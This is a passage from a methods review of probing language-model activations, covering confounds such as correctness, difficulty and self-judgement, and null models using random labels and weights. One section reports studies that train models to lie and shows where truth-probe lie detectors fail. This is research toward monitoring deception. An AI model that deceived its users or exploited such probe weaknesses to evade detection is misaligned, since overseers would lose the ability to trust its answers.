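Some evidence suggests that a push alone isn't enough. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the same Llama pair and found a direction in the base model's activations that makes the reasoning model backtrack (abandon a line of thought and return to an earlier step) when its activations are pushed along it. The same push did not make the base model backtrack. But they measured a change in style, while the transplant experiment measures correct answers, which a base model sometimes reaches unaided.

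The last test uses the regimes to choose among partial solutions. A program called PrefixGuard starts four solutions, stops each at a quarter of the token budget and continues the one with the best score, which penalises time spent in regimes that had often led to wrong answers. PrefixGuard beat self-consistency, which samples several solutions and takes the most common answer, in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 percentage points on average. Some of the gains are small relative to their spread. The largest, 12.5 points for Qwen-14B on SVAMP, comes from 21 problems and a baseline with a standard deviation of 21.7. The regimes seem to carry some information about whether a solution will succeed, but a linear probe on the same activations, or the length of the partial solution, might carry as much, and neither depends on the existence of persistent states.

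## Matching on correctness, difficulty and answer content

Two models, or one model under two prompts, rarely get the same share of questions right. If right and wrong answers come with different activations, the average activation will differ between the two groups even when nothing else does. With a share $a$ of right answers, the average of any score computed from the activations is

$$\bar m = a\,m_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,m_{\text{wrong}}$$

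Suppose a measure averages 10 on right answers and 8 on wrong ones. Raising accuracy from 50% to 90% lifts the overall average from 9.0 to 9.8, even though the average for each kind of answer stays the same.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026) encountered this effect in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*. They measured how far activations move from token to token while the reasoning model Qwen3-4B solved mathematics problems, as they added more of a worked solution to the prompt. Average movement fell when the prompt held half of the solution and returned almost to its starting level when it held all of it. But movement had declined among both right and wrong answers. The average recovered only because accuracy had risen and right answers involve more movement.

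Analysing right and wrong answers separately controls for correctness but leaves other problems. Questions that a model gets right tend to be easier, with shorter solutions and higher model confidence. The wording also differs, because refusals usually count as incorrect and often open with the same few words.

### Keeping only the problems that both models solve

To control for correctness, Harrasse and colleagues used problems that both models solved, which are mostly easy ones. The invented numbers below show how this can affect a result. Both models solve 450 of 500 easy problems and 50 of 500 hard ones. The entries are mean run lengths in sentences, with the base model to the left of each arrow and the reasoning model to the right.

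| Invented case | Easy problems | Hard problems | All 1,000 problems | 500 jointly solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection hides a difference | 4 → 4 | 4 → 8 | 4.0 → 6.0 | 4.0 → 4.4 |
| Selection creates a difference | 4 → 6 | 8 → 6 | 6.0 → 6.0 | 4.4 → 6.0 |

In the top row, the reasoning model has longer runs only on hard problems. These make up a tenth of the jointly solved set, so the difference shrinks from 2.0 sentences over the full set to 0.4. In the bottom row, opposite differences on easy and hard problems cancel out over the full set. Keeping only jointly solved problems removes most of the hard ones and leaves a difference of 1.6. This reflects a real difference on easy problems, but it would be misleading as a general claim about the two models.

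Researchers can correct for this by weighting. If each jointly solved hard problem counts nine times as much as an easy one, both rows give the same differences as the full set. But weighting can't help with problems that neither model solves, and it assumes that a model's successful attempts resemble its failed ones. Suppose half of each model's attempts at hard problems are steady, with runs of 8 sentences, and half are erratic, with runs of 4. If the base model succeeds only when it is steady and the reasoning model succeeds either way, the average run length on jointly solved hard problems will be 8 for the base model and 6 for the reasoning model. Selection alone produces this difference, since both models have the same average run length on every problem when all attempts are counted.

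Keeping only the problems that every model solved can leave very few when there are many models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the activations of 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Only five of the problems were solved by all 14 models. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1 and compares how two models arrange the same inputs. It averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved, so the models resembled one another more where most of them failed. CKA was higher still, at 0.912, on the five problems that all the models solved, but that figure means little because CKA can come close to its maximum when there are few inputs and many dimensions. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, similarity was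 lower for hard problems (0.76) than for easy ones (0.89). An analyst who kept only solved problems would therefore overstate similarity in one subject and understate it in another.

### Testing whether difficulty is enough

A researcher can also estimate how much of a probe's success difficulty explains, instead of removing difficulty from the data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) does this with 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62.2% of the questions about well-known facts, 33.3% of those about obscure facts and 19.5% of those about later events. Without the obscure facts, whether an answer was correct would nearly coincide with whether the question was about an older fact, and a probe that had only learned to detect recent dates could be mistaken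 for a correctness probe.

Kazei compared each probe with four baseline classifiers that had no access to activations. Their inputs included the question's words, length, subject and difficulty group. On Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness probe beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points over all questions and by 3.0 on the older ones, but lost by 2.5 on the obscure ones. All three differences are within the variation between test splits. The comparison also favoured the probe, because its score came from the best of 29 layers and the baseline's from the best of only four classifiers. On Llama 3.2 3B, however, the probe beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points on two public sets of trivia questions, so the result for one model does not carry over to the other.

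A classifier given such simple features may miss some of what makes a question hard. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger baseline, a probe on the activations of a different language model. If a probe on Llama's activations predicts whether Qwen will answer correctly, it cannot rely on anything internal to Qwen. Across three models and five datasets, these outside probes did about as well as probes on the model's own activations, except for one model on factual questions.

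This baseline may be too strong, because different models succeed on largely the same questions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that Llama will succeed is also a good sign that Qwen will. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, significant in all nine comparisons, but still had no advantage on mathematical ones.

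The probes were trained on all the questions, and only the test set was restricted to questions on which the models disagree. If the training set had also contained only disagreements, Qwen would have been right exactly when Llama was wrong, so an outside probe could have learned to predict Llama's success and reverse the answer. The 5% advantage may not hold for questions in general, because questions on which models disagree are often borderline for both, and all the probes scored lower on them.

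### Right and wrong answers to the same question

A language model that samples its words at random often answers the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. Comparing these attempts holds the question's difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much this can change a probe's results. Kirin tested Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through the same layers four times, on artificial logic problems. The probe received activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from attempts that had not yet stated an answer.

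Kirin scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probe scored 0.758, while a baseline using the probabilities of the sampled tokens, a measure of the model's confidence, scored 0.515. On a second set of 1,164 harder problems, Kirin added six facts about each question to the baseline, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). Across different questions, difficulty and confidence together predicted success about as well as the activations did.

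The probe scored the correct attempt above the incorrect one in 74% of 73 test pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. Both attempts in a pair answer the same question, so difficulty can't explain this result. But in 78% of all 237 pairs, the wrong attempt stated its answer sooner. The probe ordered 76% of those pairs correctly and only 52% of the others. A classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens ordered 75% of the test pairs correctly, about as well as the probe. The activations may therefore reflect a hasty start that is also visible in the text. On GSM8K, the probe ordered 53% of pairs correctly, which is compatible with chance.

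All these comparisons depend on accurate labels, and Kirin found two errors in earlier versions of the work. The first was a limit of 224 tokens per solution, under which 60.6% of the GSM8K answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the scoring program could read were correct, so many of the earlier "wrong" answers were unfinished. A probe trained on such labels learns partly to predict length. The second error was that Kirin had cut each solution where the reference answer first appeared, to keep that answer out of the probe's input, so the amount of text the probe received depended on the label it had to predict.

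Even with the question fixed and the labels correct, a probe may pick up the model's opinion of its answer instead of the answer's correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers per question from each of four models, kept one right and one wrong answer, and then asked the model whether each was correct. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model received this second question. Let $o$ be $+1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, and let $s$ be $+1$ if the model endorses the answer and $-1$ if it rejects it. In a simple model, the activation is

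$$x = \alpha\, o\, v + \beta\, s\, u + \text{noise}$$

where $v$ is a direction for correctness and $u$ a direction for self-judgement. The usual way to find a correctness direction is to subtract typical wrong answers from typical right ones. Since models mostly endorse right answers and reject wrong ones, this gives roughly $w = 2\alpha v + 2\beta u$, a mixture of the two. Now compare wrong answers that the model endorses with right answers that it rejects. Their mean activations differ by $2\beta u - 2\alpha v$, so their scores along $w$ differ by

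$$(2\beta u - 2\alpha v)\cdot(2\alpha v + 2\beta u) = 4\beta^2\lVert u\rVert^2 - 4\alpha^2\lVert v\rVert^2$$

If self-judgement affects the activations more than correctness does, the supposed correctness direction gives higher scores to wrong answers the model endorsed than to right answers it rejected. Lu found this in all eight tests that applied a direction from mathematics to questions about films or the reverse, with AUROCs for this ranking from 0.567 to 0.874. Lu computed these directions from correctness labels alone, with one right and one wrong answer per question, so matching on the question did not separate correctness from self-judgement.

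Lu also fitted separate directions for correctness and self-judgement, using all four combinations of the two. Only the self-judgement direction transferred to the other subject, and this held after Lu removed the effects of answer probability and length. The analysis included only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only judgements made with at least 70% confidence, so it can't show how often the two signals conflict in ordinary use. A model's self-judgement may also depend on how familiar or fluent an answer is.

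### Truth and the answer the task calls for

Researchers hope to use truth probes as lie detectors, but they often train them on situations in which the model has no reason to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) argues that such training data cannot show what the probe has learned. In the paper's game, a language model's prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite one. On every ally trial, the true bit and the required answer are therefore identical, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, and a probe trained on those trials could be detecting either.

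It has an exact consequence. Let $s_+$ be the probe's score on a random trial with label 1, and $s_-$ its score on a random trial with label 0. Counting ties as half,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-)$$

Reversing every label swaps $s_+$ and $s_-$, which turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$. On ally trials the two sets of labels are the same, so training a "truth probe" and training a "prescribed-answer probe" produce the same probe with the same scores. On rival trials one label is always the reverse of the other. Hence, for any probe trained only on allies,

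$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. The prescribed answer on rival trials was the opposite of the truth, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score for truth does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it, because a probe trained on ally and rival trials together, where truth and the prescribed answer sometimes differed, scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations. The letters that stood for 0 and 1 changed at random from trial to trial, so the probe could not rely on a particular output letter.

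The mixed training set was also about twice as large (700 examples against roughly 350) and included rival trials labelled with the truth. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples. The result shows that the bit can still be recovered from the activations, but it does not show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Mixed training also requires known examples of lying, which nobody has for a model that has never been caught lying.

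The identity doesn't determine which of the two labels a probe will track. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Standard validation doesn't show which label a probe tracks either. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. A single probe, trained on one reference instruction and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 for truth on rival trials across all 14. New ally-only probes, trained separately for each version, scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, which taken alone would suggest that some instructions reverse the model's representation of truth. On one version, both the new probe and the unchanged one were perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986.

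Since the prompt states the bit, a successful probe may only be detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu tested a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe could recover the stated bit by layer 4, but the mixed-trained probe for the inferred bit stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, which is evidence against direct copying. None of the models lied reliably in this version, so the most important case for lie detection, in which a model consistently lies about a truth it has to infer, remains untested.

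### Setting truth against its rivals

Outside such a game, truth is confounded with many other variables at once. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, they collected a false answer in character and a true answer from the same model acting as an ordinary assistant. A probe can tell these answers apart by recognising the prompt, because only the false answers follow a character prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

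Three further datasets each separate truth from one other property that a probe might track instead. In the likelihood test, the prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, so a false answer becomes more probable than the true one. In the belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but is not told to say so. In the compliance test, the user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to score the true answer "(13)", which breaks the instruction, above the false answer "[11]", which follows it.

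The table gives the AUROC for truth on Llama 3.3 70B. All the probes are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data.

| What the probe was trained on | Characters, own prompts | Characters, same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
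| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful, using PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
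| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the older probes score well in the left-hand column, but placing both answers after the same prompt lowers the "Did you lie?" probe's score from 0.901 to 0.328. On compliance, every older probe scores below chance except the one about being deceptive, and that probe's scores are reversed on the belief test and on the characters' own prompts. Truth and compliance are exact opposites in this dataset, so the identity from Jayabahu's game also applies here, and an AUROC of 0.032 for truth is equivalent to 0.968 for compliance.

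That figure is for the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt. This design works as intended, since the probe's score barely changes when both answers follow the same character prompt. But in the probe's training data, the true reply repeats information from the prompt and the false one contradicts it, so truth still coincides with agreement with the prompt.

von Klinski and colleagues built their own probe by adding yes/no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For these questions, the false answer is both the compliant one and by far the more probable one. The probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 on characters that share a prompt is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests and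 still scored 0.171 on the characters with a shared prompt. Some further confound must have misled it, and the new probe could have a similar weakness that these tests would not reveal.

The design also cannot separate factual truth from the assistant's usual answer. The researchers define truth as what the default assistant consistently says, and they discarded questions that the assistant got wrong, so the two coincide on every remaining question. A probe for the usual answer would pass all five tests, but it could not detect when that answer is wrong.

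### A correctness signal with little effect on answers

Usama and Chang also asked whether information about correctness is the same in different models and whether the models use it. They trained a linear probe to predict one model's successes and applied it to another model's activations. Its average accuracy was 66%, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome and 55% with shuffled labels. The gain over guessing was only about three percentage points, although it appeared in 78 of 91 pairs of models. Ashuach and colleagues found that models mostly succeed on the same questions, so a probe that detects difficulty would transfer in the same way.

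Usama and Chang then removed the activation subspace that best predicted correctness, and only 1.5% of predictions changed. They conclude that the models encode correctness but make little use of it. This test relied on the five problems that all 14 models had solved. When they repeated it with the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, an average of 5.5% of predictions changed, ranging from 3.0% to 7.0% across eight models.

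The paper cautions that the low rate could result from imprecise targeting, since the signal might be concentrated in a few attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) rather than spread over the whole activation. Switching off a single head changed up to 63.3% of the answers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, but doing so disrupts much else besides correctness, so this result does not locate the signal. The paper also notes that its method would miss information encoded nonlinearly.

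One would also expect a low rate if the probe had found difficulty. Information that a question is hard doesn't supply an answer, so deleting that information need not change the answer and would be more likely to affect whether the model hesitates or refuses. Kazei found an effect of this kind in Qwen3-1.7B. Pushing activations along a refusal direction turned most confident wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal, though only about a third became complete refusals. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the right answers intact. Measuring only whether right answers changed would have missed this effect.

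### When the difference between right and wrong is the finding

In most of these studies correctness is a nuisance. Furuya and Tanimura treat it as the outcome of interest and look for a pattern in activations that distinguishes successful reasoning from unsuccessful reasoning. Their measure, the spatiotemporal amplitude of latent transition (StALT), starts from two distances. One is how far the activation at layer $\ell$ moves between consecutive tokens, and the other is how far it moves between consecutive layers at the same token:

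$$D_{t,\ell} = \lVert h_t^{\ell} - h_{t-1}^{\ell}\rVert, \qquad E_{t,\ell} = \lVert h_t^{\ell} - h_t^{\ell-1}\rVert$$

StALT is the average movement between tokens, with more weight on layers that change the activation most:

$$\mathrm{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{e^{E_{t,\ell}}}{\sum_k e^{E_{t,k}}}\; D_{t,\ell}$$

The formula for StALT has no parameters to fit, so it can't overfit the correctness labels as a probe can. In reasoning models, StALT tends to be higher for right answers, especially in mathematics and science. The difference is weaker in models without reasoning training and in subjects such as history and law. Furuya and Tanimura take this as a sign that StALT reflects computation during reasoning.

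Solution length is an obvious alternative explanation, because these models write shorter solutions to problems they get right. The table compares the AUROC of StALT with that of a rule that scores shorter solutions higher, on the mathematics problems of MATH-500 and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. It also shows the AUROC of StALT when computed from only the first quarter of each solution.

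| Model | MATH-500: StALT | MATH-500: length | MATH-500: StALT, first quarter | GPQA: StALT | GPQA: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

On MATH-500, token count predicts correctness at least as well as StALT for four of the five models, though the two could still measure different things. To separate them, Furuya and Tanimura grouped solutions by length and found that StALT still predicted correctness within the groups. They show this only for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, and length still varies somewhat within each group.

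The study does not hold difficulty fixed. Even among solutions of similar length, the wrong ones will come more often from hard problems. Difficulty could explain the scores for the first quarter of the solution, since a problem is hard from the first token, whereas a mistake may come much later. The scores could also arise because the model starts some attempts well and others badly. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would distinguish these possibilities, and the researchers may already have the data because they ran every benchmark five times.

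The interventions show that StALT is not just a measure of accuracy. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to the test problems raised accuracy slightly and steadily lowered StALT. Supplying the solution in the prompt also raised accuracy and lowered StALT within each group. Both interventions also shortened the model's solutions and probably changed their wording.

StALT is based on movement between neighbouring tokens, so wording may affect it a great deal. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B answered more questions correctly with its thinking mode on, but StALT was higher with it off. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that the long solutions written in thinking mode contain many tokens that recall facts or compare options, which lower the average. If so, StALT depends on the types of tokens in a solution, and right and wrong solutions may differ in that too. Ruling this out would require matching attempts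 on token type as well as on problem and length.

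## Random labels and random weights as null models

Matching on correctness or difficulty removes only the confounds that a researcher has thought of and can measure. Null models are less targeted. The researcher randomises either the labels or the network's weights and checks how much of the original result remains. Whatever remains with random labels reflects what the probe can learn by itself, while whatever remains with random weights reflects what the architecture and the input supply without training.

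### Random labels for words

A probe that correctly names the part of speech of 97% of words from a language model's activations may be reading the part of speech from the activations. It may also be recognising each word and recalling from its training labels that, for example, "table" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this memorisation, called a control task. They randomly assigned each word type (a distinct word in the vocabulary) one of 45 part-of-speech tags, drawn in proportion to the tags' real frequencies, and kept that tag for the word in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and recall its tag, and it can only guess at words that were absent from its training data.

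Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

These are the results in per cent for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
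| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not help. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the random ones.

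The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The larger probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the linear probe more often tagged it correctly as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined two separate cues, the final "s" and the fact that the word is part of a name. If so, the larger probe built a category that the activation did not contain in that form.

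Selectivity should not be the only criterion for choosing a probe. Hewitt and Liang tuned all their probes for selectivity on a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. A probe with two hidden layers was still more accurate than a bilinear one (92.8% against 91.0%) but less selective (3.0 against 7.9). Some information about sentence structure may exist only in a nonlinear form, and a researcher who always picks the most selective probe would miss it.

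### What accuracy on random labels measures

The argument for selectivity assumes that accuracy on random tags depends on the probe alone, since no network could have learned tags that the researcher invented afterwards. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that contradicts this. Their method has no separate classifier. It rewrites the probing question as text, puts up to 200 trainable vectors in front of it and lets the language model GPT-2 predict the label. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

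| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Always the most common tag | 12.58 | 6.58 | 12.58 | 6.58 |

Prompting is the best of the three methods by the random-weight test, because it learns almost nothing from an untrained network, but the worst by the control task, where its selectivity is 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. Li and colleagues conclude that it is wrong to assume that accuracy on random tags measures only the probe. If it did, replacing the network's weights would not change that accuracy, but it fell from 74.48% to 7.66%.

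A probe can succeed at a control task only if the activation identifies the word in a form the probe can use and the probe has enough capacity to store the list of tags. Training affects how easily the probe can identify the word. Hewitt and Liang's results showed this, because the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags in ELMo's first layer and 65.2% in its second. They used this difference to argue that the first layer does slightly better on real tags (97.2% against 96.6%) because words are easier to identify there. Selectivity therefore works well for comparing probes on one layer, but a difference between layers or networks may only reflect how easily a probe can identify words.

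High selectivity rules out a probe that memorises words one by one, but not a probe that relies on some other property that many words share. For example, a probe that had learned to call words ending in "-ly" adverbs would be highly selective, because the rule helps with real tags and not with random ones. The usual interpretation, which Barez and colleagues give, is therefore too strong when it takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property.

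The low scores for prompting on random weights also underestimate what the method can learn by itself. Its trainable vectors work by steering the network's own computation, and a random network gives them little to steer. Li and colleagues suggest that the random network's noise may hinder learning. With a trained network, the method learned most of an arbitrary word list.

### Shuffling the labels of whole examples

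Many studies shuffle the labels of individual examples instead of assigning random labels to word types. This is a different test, because no rule then connects the training labels with the test labels, and a probe of any size should score at chance on new examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports this result for a three-class probe on 13 language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probe depends on meaningful labels. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any confound, so a probe that had learned only document length would have fallen to chance too.

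Shuffling the labels helps researchers find errors in the analysis, such as test items that leak into the training set, and measure how much choosing the best result inflates a score. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) probes four models for whether they will answer medical questions correctly. With shuffled labels, the mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but the AUROC at the best layer averaged 0.557 and reached 0.622 in one case, even though the labels were random. The AUROCs with real labels were 0.71 to 0.77, so the result holds up, but researchers who report the best layer should compare it with the best layer under shuffling.

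A shuffle can test for a specific confound if it moves labels only among examples that share the confound. He et al. probed the language model Pythia-160M for the categories of WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. They shuffled labels only among tokens that had similar frequency, length and vector norm and that matched in type and in whether they began with a space. A probe that relied on these features would keep its accuracy after such a shuffle. They also trained a probe on the features alone.

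### Controlling for position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed two controls for a confound in reasoning models. For each token in a chain of thought, the series of steps a model writes before its answer, they copied the activation at a late layer into a second run in which the same model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. Across 25 tasks, 17% of activations in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B were recovering.

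A linear probe could predict whether an activation recovers the answer, but early activations in a chain do so more often than late ones, so the probe might only be estimating the token's position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by using position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position in different chains. This preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions have the successful activations.

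| Mean AUROC over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Selectivity, measured here as a difference in AUROC, is 0.221 and 0.197 against the random labels and 0.284 and 0.263 against the shuffled ones. The shuffled labels are the more direct test because they show how well a probe could score from the positions' actual success rates, which is not far above chance. Selectivity against this control was positive in all 50 combinations of task and model, but it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a causal judgement task, where the probe scored 0.524.

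Position thus explains little of the result, but question difficulty could explain more. Mehrafarin and Konstas computed each AUROC over all the questions in a task, and some chains contain many more recovering activations than others. A probe that recognised easy questions would score well on the real labels and poorly on the shuffled ones, because shuffling labels within a position also separates them from their questions. The same applies to a probe that recognises kinds of token, such as digits. Scoring the probe separately within each chain would hold the question constant.

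Shuffling each position independently also breaks up runs of equal labels along a chain. *Refit the Probe* (2026) avoids this by moving each sequence's whole series of labels to another sequence, which keeps the success rate at each position and the order of the labels. On a task that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even, probes on the moved labels scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while probes on the real ones scored at least 0.9997. This shuffle also separates labels from their sequences, so it would not settle the question of difficulty in the chain-of-thought study.

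### Sentiment in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* randomises the network itself, which the controls above leave unchanged. It opens with a demonstration on BERT, an early transformer language model. The researchers replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then computed the principal components at every layer and correlated each one with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. A probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than expected from a network that had learned nothing.

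The correlations come from the same error as in the salmon study, since the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. The probe is a harder problem, because a random network can carry real information about sentiment. It gives every occurrence of a word the same input vector, and random layers mix these vectors without erasing them. The average over a sentence therefore still depends on which words it contains, and words like "awful" reveal the sentiment. Similarly, Li and colleagues' probe with hidden layers found the right part of speech for 47.89% of words in a random GPT-2, compared with 12.58% for always guessing the most common tag.

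*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in small groups of a model's raw dimensions. Across three newer models, the average score was 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights and 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. This paper also attributes the above-chance scores with random weights to similarities between input vectors that survive random layers. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find plausible features in random networks, and alignment methods to find plausible causal explanations. Chance is therefore too low a baseline for a claim about what a network has learned.

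### Testing a finding against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose a number that measures the finding, such as a probe's accuracy on new examples, and compute it for the trained network. Call it $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Draw new random weights for the same architecture and repeat the entire analysis on this network, including the training of a new probe.
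3. Do this $B$ times, which gives $B$ null results.
4. Count the null results that are at least as large as $T_{\text{obs}}$ and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null results} \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}$$

Suppose the trained network scores 0.81 and is compared with 20 random networks. If the random networks score between 0.66 and 0.79, none reaches 0.81, so $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$. If one of them scores 0.82 instead, $p = 2/21 \approx 0.095$, and the result is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

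The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be one more draw from the same distribution, and each of the 21 networks would have a 1/21 probability of ranking first. Without the added 1, the formula could give a $p$ of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

The test is valid for any $B$, but a small $B$ limits what it can show. With 20 draws, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, and the trained network has to beat every draw to reach it. The same limit applies to He and colleagues' study, which used 20 shuffles per test. With a single random network, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/2. *The Signs Were Always There* uses one random copy per model. The gaps it reports are wide and appear in all three models, but one copy can't show how much such random networks vary.

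Testing several layers requires many more random networks. BERT has 12 layers, and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require $p$ to be at most 0.0042 at any one layer, which takes at least 239 random networks. Comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random one requires fewer, and it is fair because both the trained and random networks benefit equally from the selection.

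Including fully random weights in the test limits salmon-like artefacts to the test's error rate but does not eliminate them, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that none can remain. If researchers ran the test on a random network as though it were the trained one, the result could still be significant up to 5% of the time.

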